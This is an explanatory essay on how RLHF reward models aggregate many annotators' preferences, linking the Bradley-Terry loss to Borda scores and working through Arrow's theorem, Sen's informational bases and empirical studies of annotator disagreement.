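# The information reward models need to combine many people's feedback fairly

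## How feedback from many people becomes one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models using people's judgments of the models' responses. People called annotators see two or more responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any response a numerical score. Further training then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores.

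Many people supply the choices and they often disagree, yet each response ends up with one score. Fitting a reward model is therefore a collective decision as well as a prediction. Economists and philosophers have studied such problems since the 1950s in social choice theory, which is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Much of the theory concerns what information is needed to do this. For example, weighing one person's loss against another's gain requires some way to compare the two, which a list of choices may not provide.

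### From comparisons to a policy

Training usually runs in three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains for statisticians. First, the model learns to imitate answers people have written. These answers are expensive, and qualities like tone or tact have no single correct version to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the second stage collects comparisons. In one of the survey's examples, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed. The annotator chose the second answer.

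The reward model is often itself a language model, except that engineers have swapped its final layer, which predicts the next word, for one that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the number it gives response A. The usual link between these scores and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so an annotator should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, so comparisons can be used to estimate differences in reward but not its zero point.

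To fit the scores, engineers minimise the logistic loss, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as a sum over all the comparisons in the data:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, each comparison where the annotator picked A adds 0.31 to the loss, and each where the annotator picked B adds 1.31. The scores with the smallest total loss are the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

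The third stage trains the policy, which is the model's rule for producing responses, written as a probability for each response to a prompt. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward of π's responses − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model after the first stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π₀, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. In the ideal case, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

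Human comparisons are now one signal among several. xAI (2026) describes the last stage of training for its model Grok 4.20 as using "human and synthetic reward signals", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company combines AI judges and automatic checks with a reward model that learns only from human preference data for helpfulness and safety. That reward model reads several responses together and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each, rather than using the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward is the predicted probability of a 5, so feedback from annotators at several vendors is still reduced to a single number.

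### One reward plus noise

The logistic loss adds every comparison to the same sum without recording who made it, so the method treats annotators as interchangeable. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) states the underlying assumption that there is one true reward function and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. This assumption is reasonable for the question about the South African president, where anyone who picks Zuma has made a mistake.

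Pooling labels is less reasonable when people want different things. Suppose 70% of the labels favour A over B. Every annotator might lean mildly towards A and choose it seven times in ten, or 70% of annotators might firmly want A and 30% firmly want B. Both cases produce the same pooled data and the same fitted gap in reward, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the two responses start out equally likely, the trained model gives A 70% of the time when τ is 1 and more than 99.9% of the time when τ is 0.1. Nobody loses much from the lower τ if everyone leans mildly towards A, but if annotators are firmly split, 30% of them almost never get the answer they want.

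With more than two responses, a reward model fit to everyone's pooled feedback ranks them, under ideal conditions, by Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Much of the disagreement between people seems to be real, so it matters whether this is a good way to settle it.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Ratings could differ simply because people from different backgrounds ask about different things, so the researchers also looked at cases where many participants had sent nearly the same prompt. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked "Does God exist?" Ratings still differed in these cases. Among US participants,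 the model that most often came first did so only 45% of the time, against at most three rivals. PRISM leans towards conflict by design, because the researchers told participants to spend some of their conversations on values and controversies.

People also disagree about responses to ordinary requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators had judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators took opposite sides and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth of cases came from prompts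 with two sensible readings, and outright errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

So most of this disagreement is about taste rather than politics, though the researchers sorted it into causes by their own reading and agreed only moderately. But someone who wants a short answer and gets a long one is still worse off, and treating the disagreement as noise ignores that loss. The original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs with the most disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on all the individual labels, the models still scored one response above the other by about as much on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

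Evidence from two studies suggests that people disagree widely within countries and demographic groups, so one reward per group would not be enough. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among model-generated responses, most of which the researchers had selected to differ in values, such as secular versus traditional, and preferences varied widely within every country. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Men's toxicity ratings were 18% lower than women's in the researchers' regression, but agreement on toxicity within each gender,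 political and ethnic group they examined was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study's headline figure, that ratings of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases, is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts a 4 and a 5 as different.

Some conflict in feedback arises because a forced choice makes people name a winner even when they would be content with either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Asked for the date of the country's independence, for example, a Malaysian might accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw and often accepted more than one answer to the same prompt, which a single pick cannot record. On 79% of the 107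 prompts, at least two of the three responses were each approved by at least two of the three people who judged them. This does not by itself show agreement between people, because independent random judgments with a 65% acceptance rate would produce a figure of about 80%.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Some labels don't express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The paper compares pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator, and counts a pair as inconsistent if the ratings are at least 15 points apart. By that test, 20% of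 the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

Some people's ratings are inconsistent in ways that are hard to explain. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

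Ghafouri and colleagues' main result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. Dropping any set of annotators would flip some close votes, so the direction of the change matters more than the number of flips. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way yields a better reward model.

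They argue more broadly that researchers should find out whether the labels are preferences before debating how to combine them. That seems right, but annotators with clear preferences can still disagree, so researchers may still need to decide how to combine their labels.

### What a fair result could mean

Social choice theory starts from utility, a number that measures how good a response is for a particular person. A utility profile is a table of these numbers, with a row for each person and a column for each response. An aggregation rule turns this table, or the feedback that results from it, into one ranking, score or policy. A pooled reward model is one of many aggregation rules.

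Take a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Zhang, Milli and colleagues use this prompt to show how two groups of users can want different things, one a reply that draws on faith and the other a secular reply. Add a third reply that mentions both, and suppose three people have these utilities:

| | Faith-based reply | Secular reply | Mixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 5 |
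| Ben | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | 0 | 3 | 2 |

One idea of fairness is equal influence, meaning that everyone's feedback counts the same and swapping two people's answers doesn't change the result. Majority voting has this property, and under it the secular reply wins two to one. Pooled comparisons may not have it, because an annotator who labels 500 pairs adds 100 times as many terms to the loss as one who labels five. Equal influence among annotators also doesn't help people who were never asked, so Conitzer and colleagues treat the choice of annotators as part of the same problem.

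Someone who wants the greatest average benefit would instead choose the faith-based reply, which averages 3.3, against 3 for the mixed reply and 2 for the secular one. But a higher average can leave some people worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting random groups of 100 US participants pick a language model for everyone. All-white groups tended to pick models that the whole population rated higher than those picked by representative groups, but non-white participants fared worse with them.

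Protecting the worst-off person leads to the mixed reply, the only one that leaves nobody at zero. Under proportional representation, the policy could produce the faith-based reply a third of the time and the secular one two-thirds of the time, matching the share of people who want each, instead of always giving a single winning reply. Language models already choose their responses partly at random, so this needs no new mechanism. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest picking a small set of answers that represents people well and listing them all in one response.

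So far we have taken the numbers in the table as given. If we divide Ana's row by five, so that it reads 2, 0 and 1, she still ranks the replies in the same order, but the secular reply now has the highest average. If we instead add 5 to each of her original entries, the averages keep their order, but the rule that protects the worst-off now picks the secular reply, because its lowest entry has risen to 3. Neither change affects the majority vote.

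To maximise average benefit, we therefore need to know whether Ana's 10 is really more than three times Ben's 3. To protect the worst-off, we need to know whether Ana at 0 is worse off than Ben at 2. We can't learn either from Ana's ranking of the replies. Combining feedback without such comparisons is also difficult, because Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that no rule based on rankings alone can meet a short list of mild conditions. Which comparisons of people's gains, losses and levels of well-being do we need before we can combine their feedback, and how much of that information can we get from annotators' choices and ratings?

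## What each aggregation rule must be able to compare

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem have these utilities for three possible responses to a prompt:

| | Response x | Response y | Response z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Cem | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The totals are 12, 11 and 10, so a rule that maximises the sum picks x. The max-min rule picks the response whose worst-off person does best, which is y, because nobody falls below 3 under it. The Borda rule picks z, which scores two-thirds, compared with a half for y and a third for x.

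As with Ana's numbers earlier, we can change which response the sum and max-min pick without changing anyone's ranking. If we halve Ann's utilities, the totals become 7.5, 9 and 9.5, and the sum picks z. If we instead add 10 to her original utilities, the lowest utility under each response becomes 1, 3 and 4, and max-min picks z. If we take the square root of all nine original utilities, the totals become 5.41, 5.73 and 5.24, and the sum picks y. The Borda scores stay the same each time, so we can use Borda when we know only people's rankings. But Arrow's theorem shows that every rule based on rankings, including Borda, has at least one flaw.

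### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn people's rankings into one social ranking. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, lists the four conditions that Arrow set for them:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a ranking whatever combination of rankings people have. The result must be consistent, so if x is at least as good as y, and y as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
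- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always decide the social ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four when there are at least three options.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose Ann ranks three responses x, y, z from best to worst, while Ben ranks them y, z, x and Cem ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three people prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

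Borda scores fail independence. With the original utilities, z beats y. If Ann comes to like x less and ranks it between y and z, y and z tie at two-thirds. The result for that pair changes even though nobody has changed how they rank y against z.

The standard proof of the theorem uses groups that always get their way when they agree. The Pareto condition makes everyone together such a group. We can divide the group in two and give people a cycle like the one above: the first half ranks x, y, z, the second half y, z, x, and anyone outside the group z, x, y. The whole group prefers y to z, so y must rank above z. If y also ranks above x, the second half has gotten its way against everyone else, since nobody else prefers y to x. If it does not, then x ranks above z, and the first half has gotten its way against everyone else. By independence, this result does not depend on the rest of the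 rankings, and the Pareto condition helps extend it to every other pair. One of the halves therefore always gets its way, and repeating the division on that half eventually leaves a single person, the dictator.

### Utility profiles in place of rankings

Arrow's rules start from rankings, so his theorem alone does not show whether the impossibility comes from his conditions or from the lack of information. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen found a way to separate these two possibilities. In his version, a rule starts from a whole utility profile, and independence means that the social ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y. An invariance requirement specifies which changes to the utilities must leave the social ranking unchanged. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes such requirements as making some types of information "inadmissible".

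With rankings only, for example, the result must stay the same when we apply any increasing function to Ann's numbers, another to Ben's and a third to Cem's. Such changes include halving Ann's numbers, adding 10 to them, and taking the square root of everyone's numbers. The sum and max-min fail this requirement but meet Arrow's four conditions in Sen's version, so only the ban on comparing people excludes them.

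Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that Arrow's original independence condition amounts to Sen's version of independence plus the rankings-only requirement. We can therefore give up one part and keep the other.

### Why strength of preference is not enough

Knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough if we can't compare one person's scale with another's. For example, if Ann's utility falls by 5 from x to y and by 3 from y to z, we know that the first step matters more to her, but not how her units compare with Ben's. Sen proved that even with this added information, still no rule meets all the conditions.

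Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, give a short argument for why. Under separate scales, the rule must ignore any change that multiplies each person's numbers by a positive constant and adds another constant, where both constants can differ between people. This looks less demanding than rankings only, where the rule must also ignore curved changes such as taking the square root.

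When the rule can use only two responses at a time, the two requirements are the same. Ann's utilities for x and y are 9 and 4, and their square roots are 3 and 2. Multiplying by 0.2 and adding 1.2 also turns 9 and 4 into 3 and 2. Such a match always exists because a straight line can pass through any two points. A third response is needed to tell the two changes apart. Ann's utility for z is 1, and its square root is 1, but 0.2 × 1 + 1.2 is 1.4. Under independence, the rule cannot use z to rank x against y, so the strength of people's preferences gives the rule no information beyond their rankings. Baccelli quotes Sen's verdict that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", where cardinality means that the differences between one person's utilities are meaningful.

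*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) shows that a shared starting point does not help either if it is arbitrary and people's scales have different units. We could add 1 to everyone's numbers, multiply each person's by a different factor, and then subtract 1 from everyone's. This shifts each person's numbers by a different amount, so the common starting point is lost. A fixed, meaningful zero would be more useful. If utilities are positive, we could then multiply people's numbers together, as Nash welfare does, and changing one person's unit would not affect the ranking.

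### Which rules each kind of comparison allows

To escape the impossibility while keeping independence, we need some facts that hold between people. These are the main informational bases, where u is a person's utility, a is a positive number, and a subscript i marks a number that can differ from person to person:

| Informational basis | Changes the rule must ignore | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
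| Rankings only | a different increasing function for each person | none |
| Separate scales | u becomes aᵢu + bᵢ | none |
| Common unit | u becomes au + bᵢ | the sum |
| Common levels | the same increasing function for everyone | the utility at a fixed position, such as that of the worst-off person, and refinements such as leximin |
| Common scale | u becomes au + b | the sum, the rules for common levels, and various mixtures |
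| Common ratio scale | u becomes au | all of these, and power means |

The last column assumes unrestricted domain, Pareto, independence and anonymity. Anonymity is the equal influence described earlier. It means people can swap places without changing the result, which rules out dictators and unequal weights.

The more we know about how people's scales compare, the fewer changes to those scales the rule must ignore. A rule that needs only separate scales therefore also works when the scales share a common unit, but a rule that needs a common unit may fail with separate scales. Knowing that scales share a common unit does not tell us that they share common levels, or vice versa.

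### From a common unit to the sum

If people's gains and losses are measured in a common unit, we can say that Ann gains more from one change than Ben loses from another. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the sum is then the only rule that meets independence, anonymity and the strong Pareto condition. Strong Pareto ranks one response above another whenever somebody gains and nobody loses.

The proof adapts the mathematician John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty. Independence and strong Pareto imply that only the lists of utilities matter, not which responses they belong to. The main step is showing that any two lists with the same total tie. Anonymity lets us reorder a list. A common unit lets us subtract the same amount from one person's utility under both responses, because this leaves every gain and loss unchanged.

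Compare x, which gives people 9, 1 and 2, with an imaginary response w that gives everyone 4. Both lists add up to 12.

1. Put each list in increasing order, which gives (1, 2, 9) for x and (4, 4, 4) for w.
2. In each position, subtract the smaller of the two numbers from both. This leaves (0, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 0).
3. Reorder to get (0, 0, 5) and (0, 2, 3), then subtract again to get (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0).
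4. Reorder once more, and both lists are (0, 0, 2).

The lists are now identical, so they tie. Nothing we did could affect which response was better, so x and w must tie as well. Response y gives people 4, 4 and 3, so w beats y because Cem does better under w and nobody does worse. Since x ties with w and w beats y, x beats y.

It makes no difference that x leaves Ben with only 1. We could add any amount to Ben's utilities without changing the gains and losses, so the rule can't take account of how badly off he is. Roberts explains that if we drop anonymity, the rule can also be a weighted sum, in which some people's gains count for more than others'.

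Knowing the order of people's gains and losses is not quite enough to compare two responses by their sum of utilities. When we move from response y to response x, Ann gains 5, Ben loses 3 and Cem loses 1. If Cem lost 2.5 instead, the order of the three amounts would be the same, but the total loss would exceed Ann's gain. Roberts proves that if a rule can use only the order of the gains and losses between the two responses it is ranking, it has to add up two people's utilities and ignore everyone else's.

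We can get around this by using other responses to measure the gains and losses. Ben gains 1 from moving from y to z, the same amount Cem loses from moving from y to x. Ben's drop from z to x, which is 4, therefore equals the combined loss to Ben and Cem from moving from y to x. Ann's gain from that move is bigger than 4, so x has the higher total. We have used z to rank x against y. Roberts remarks that few people realise the standard results depend on using other options in this way, since their independence condition applies only after someone has used the full set of options to construct the utilities.

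### From common levels to the worst-off

With common levels, we can say that Ben is worse off than Cem under x, but not by how much. The rule must give the same result when we apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers. Taking square roots changed which option had the higher sum, from x to y, so we can no longer use the sum.

According to Blackorby and Bossert's survey, if we add a continuity condition, so that small changes in utility cannot cause sudden jumps in the ranking, the rule must use the utility of the person in one fixed position, from worst-off to best-off. Max-min uses the worst-off person. We could also use the best-off person, which would select x, or the middle person, which would leave y and z tied at 4.

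D'Aspremont and Gevers narrow this down with a condition called separability: people who are indifferent between all the responses should not influence the result. Suppose Dora joins the group with a utility of 0 for every response. Under max-min, the three responses now tie, because Dora is always the worst-off. Leximin, a refinement of max-min, moves on to the next-worst-off person whenever there is a tie, so it compares 1, 3 and 1 and still picks y.

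Under common levels, only leximin and its mirror image, which starts from the best-off person, satisfy separability, independence, anonymity and strong Pareto. D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude the mirror image by adding an equity condition.

Under leximin, a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweighs a huge loss for any number of people who remain better off. Here, this follows largely from the lack of information, because we cannot tell a tiny gain from a huge one when we can compare only levels. Some people also find it morally attractive.

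The sum also meets separability and the equity condition, so in d'Aspremont and Gevers's framework the two rules differ only in the comparisons they use. It would be odd to settle an old argument about equality by that difference alone. As d'Aspremont and Gevers suggest, once we can compare people at all, it is more natural to assume we can compare both gains and levels.

### A common scale, and a table for AI

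With a common scale, the available rules include the sum, leximin and compromises between them. One compromise scores each response by adding half its average utility to half its lowest utility. This gives x 2.5, y 3.33 and z 2.17, so y wins. But this rule violates separability. If Dora, who gives every response 0, joins the group, the lowest utility becomes 0 for every response, so only the averages matter and x wins. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with at least three people, only leximin or a rule that follows the sum except perhaps in ties can satisfy separability, anonymity, strong Pareto and a minimal equity condition.

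Even with a common scale, we are limited in how we can treat inequality. In Roberts's example, utilities of (10, 10) for two people are as good as (8, 14). Halving the distances from 10, which is an allowed change, means (10, 10) must also be as good as (9, 12). Doubling them means it must be as good as (6, 18). We can't become more averse to inequality as the gap grows, because we can't distinguish a large gap from a small one measured in other units.

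A common ratio scale adds a zero that means the same for everyone, so we can say that Ann is twice as well off as Ben. This allows power means, which score a response by

(average of u^q)^(1/q)

The power mean with q = 1 is the ordinary average. As q falls, low utilities count for more, with Nash welfare at q = 0 and max-min as the limit when q goes to minus infinity. For Ann, Ben and Cem, the choice switches from x to y once q drops below about 0.77. The choice also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. With q = 0.5, the power mean picks y, but it picks x if we add 10 to all nine utilities. Even if we know the zero, choosing q remains a moral choice.

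Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, apply these results to AI. They define an AI agent as aligned if its actions maximise society's expected future welfare, with later welfare counting for less, and they measure welfare at each point in time by a power mean. A table in their appendix lists the rules that each informational basis allows, given unrestricted domain, independence, weak Pareto and anonymity.

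Those conditions are not enough to justify the table. For common levels, it lists only the lowest and highest utility, although the middle person's utility also qualifies. For a common scale, it lists only the lowest, the highest and the sum, which leaves out compromises like the one above. Separability would exclude these extra rules, but the table does not list it as a condition. For power means, the usual theorems also require continuity.

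Separability is a substantive view about whose situation should matter, so the main text's phrase "additional small technical assumptions" understates its importance. Someone could reasonably think that Dora's poverty is relevant to how the others should share their gains.

The power means in the table also require positive utilities, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume. Hammond (2020), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, notes that Roberts made the same assumption in 1980 when proving the results behind the table. Hammond also found a counterexample to the Roberts theorem that Berdoz and Wattenhofer use to show that the best outcome maximises some welfare function. A slightly stronger continuity condition repairs the theorem. All the bases in the table meet this condition automatically except the ratio scale, where taking logarithms of positive utilities solves the problem.

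The same appendix lists the implications between invariance requirements in the wrong direction, with the requirement for a common ratio scale implying the one for a common scale, and so on up to rankings only. By that list, any rule that meets the requirement for a common unit also meets the one for separate scales, but the sum meets only the first, as halving Ann's numbers shows. D'Aspremont and Gevers draw the arrows from rankings only towards a common scale, and Baccelli gives the same direction. The mistake doesn't affect the table, where more rules become available as the information gets richer.

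### Does the theorem apply to reward models?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, treating annotators as the voters and a model's possible outputs as the candidates. Any rule that always gives a consistent ranking and meets the Pareto condition and independence must then let one annotator's preferences determine the ranking. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for aligning a model democratically. Mishra recommends that developers disclose the voting rule they use and build models for particular groups of users rather than one model for everyone.

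Arrow's theorem applies when annotators rank three or more responses, but it doesn't imply that reward models are dictatorial or that all aggregation rules are equally good. For example, a pooled reward model that ranks responses by Borda score gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives but keeps the theorem's other conditions. People can disagree about whether this is a good trade.

Mishra's example shows the difficulty, though not in the way the paper describes. In it, 30% of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C, while 45% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. The paper reports that plurality voting picks A and majority voting picks B. In fact, plurality voting picks B, which has the most first places, and pairwise majority voting has no winner, because 55% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A.

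Mishra also uses another theorem of Sen's, which shows that the Pareto condition can conflict with letting people decide their own private matters. The theorem is sound, but Mishra's example does not show this conflict. Two annotators rank three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, or a neutral answer. The first ranks them neutral, fascist, not fascist, and the second ranks them not fascist, neutral, fascist. Mishra takes respecting individual preferences to mean putting neutral above fascist and "not fascist" above neutral. This result satisfies the Pareto condition, because the only preference the annotators share is for neutral over fascist. It is also doubtful whether an answer that every user receives is a private matter for any one annotator.

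Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, cite Mishra's paper as a direct application of voting theory and argue that such results need adjusting before they are applied to RLHF. In an election, the list of candidates is fixed, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible prompts and responses are endless, each annotator compares only a few pairs, and the annotators may not represent the users. The goal also differs, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig therefore separate the problem of predicting how judgments extend to new responses from the problem of deciding how to combine judgments when people disagree. They say research on RLHF has dealt almost exclusively with the first.

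These differences mostly make the problem harder. If a rule cannot meet Arrow's conditions when everyone ranks every response to a prompt, it won't meet them with only a few comparisons from each person. Dai and Fleisig's assumption that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features of the text could help, because it limits the rankings people can have. With many features, though, people could still rank a few responses in any order.

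Adapting the voting conditions can also introduce comparisons that the originals did not need. In an election, an option that beats every other in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and many theorists think it should win. In Dai and Fleisig's version, if people's average reward for one response is higher than for another by some margin, the reward model must score it higher by that margin. They present this average as capturing majority preference, but the two can differ. Ann, Ben and Cem's average is higher for x than for y, although two of the three prefer y. Halving Ann's numbers gives y the higher average. The adapted condition therefore needs everyone's rewards to be in a common unit, which a majority vote does not need because it uses only rankings.

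### Ways out

Arrow's conditions cannot all hold together, so anyone who combines feedback has to give up at least one. The most direct solution is to obtain richer information and then use the sum, leximin or a compromise between them. Roberts distinguishes two reasons why we might lack this information. Comparisons between people could be meaningless, as the economist Lionel Robbins claimed in 1935, or meaningful but missing from the data. If they are only missing, we can try to estimate them, and we may not need all of them. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) develops a theory for cases between full comparability and none.

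But somebody has to decide which numbers count as comparable. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe this as a preparation stage before the theory, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about it. For reward models, whoever designs the feedback form and the training method makes this decision, even if they don't think of it that way.

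We could also drop independence, as Borda does. Roberts defends this by arguing that if we know only people's rankings, the gap between two neighbouring places on Ann's list is as likely to be larger than a gap on Cem's list as smaller, so our best guess is that they are equal. Maximising the sum under this guess gives the Borda ranking. In our example this is a poor guess, because it treats Ann's drop of 5 from x to y as equal to Cem's drop of 1 from z to y.

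Baccelli argues that dropping independence is another way of letting in comparisons between people, though many social choice theorists treat it as an alternative to them. The example supports Baccelli, because Borda treats one step down anyone's list as the same loss. D'Aspremont and Gevers warn in the 2002 chapter that comparisons that are a by-product of a voting method are unlikely to be good enough for judging what is best for society. So a method that drops independence still needs some defence of the comparisons it makes.

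Restricting preferences can work when a disagreement has a simple structure. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each person has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. With an odd number of people, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the response closest to the middle person's ideal length tends to win. This case is plausible, since length was the most common cause of disagreement in the two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined. But real responses also differ in tone, content and accuracy, and cycles can return when people trade these off differently. Even without cycles, majority voting doesn't measure how much the minority loses.

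Arrow asked for a single fixed ranking, but we could instead choose at random, for example by drawing a person by lot and giving everyone that person's favourite response. This produces the proportional representation described earlier. It requires only people's first choices, and it never picks a response if everyone prefers the same alternative. For Ann, Ben and Cem, it would pick x a third of the time and z two-thirds, but never y, although nobody ranks y last. If the utilities in the table are comparable, the lottery's expected total is 10.67, below the 11 that y gives for certain.

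The last option is to give different people different outputs. Ann could receive x while Ben and Cem receive z, so everybody would get their favourite without anyone comparing utilities. Mishra's proposal for models aligned to particular groups is similar. This works best when a response affects only the person who reads it and the members of each group want the same thing. If members disagree, their group still needs a way to combine their feedback. Some decisions, such as whether a model should help with a dangerous request, also affect people outside the group.

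## The standard reward model, fitted to pooled comparisons

The standard reward model violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an ideal fit to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda score. We can derive that ranking in two steps.

### From the loss to Borda scores

Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons, and the reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores it gives the others. Fix a prompt. Let D(z) be the share of response z among the responses that developers sample for comparison, and let P(y ≻ z) be the chance that a random annotator prefers y to z. Writing σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^−t), the average logistic loss is

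loss(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses. If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss changes at the rate

D(y) × Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) P(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the reward model's prediction of it. The best fit therefore predicts every response's overall win rate correctly, although it can be wrong about particular pairs.

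The second step follows because the left-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y). So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem always choose the response they prefer. Ann ranks the responses x, y, z from best to worst, while Ben and Cem rank them z, y, x. If developers sample all three equally often, the fitted rewards are −0.47 for x, 0 for y and 0.47 for z. The model predicts that z beats y 61% of the time and beats x 72% of the time. In fact, z beats each of them two-thirds of the time, which is the average of the two predictions.

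Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and colleagues connected it to Borda voting in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF, and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar work in 2014. They treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", which affects the labels but is never shown to the reward model. The same result holds for other hidden context, such as whether an annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

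Their version adds a small penalty on squared scores, because unanimous comparisons could otherwise push the scores apart without limit. If developers sample all pairs equally often, the penalty doesn't change the ranking, because it only adds another term that increases with r(y).

Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Ann prefers y to z, but z wins. If she pretends to prefer y to x, y's Borda score rises to two-thirds and y ties with z.

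### The choice of alternatives matters

In the win-rate equation, the reward for y depends on how y does against every response that developers sample. The ranking of two responses can therefore change even when nobody changes their mind about anything. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups of people:

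| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility, at 5. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and developers sample responses 1 and 2 equally often. The fitted reward model ranks response 2 above response 1 if response 3 makes up 2% of the sample, but reverses that order if response 3 makes up 4%.

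Responses 1 and 2 are almost tied head to head, with response 2 winning 50.2% of the time. But against response 3, response 1 wins 57% of the time and response 2 only 52%. Comparisons with response 3 therefore raise response 1's score relative to response 2's, and the model ranks response 1 higher once response 3's share reaches about 3.7%. This happens even with unlimited comparisons.

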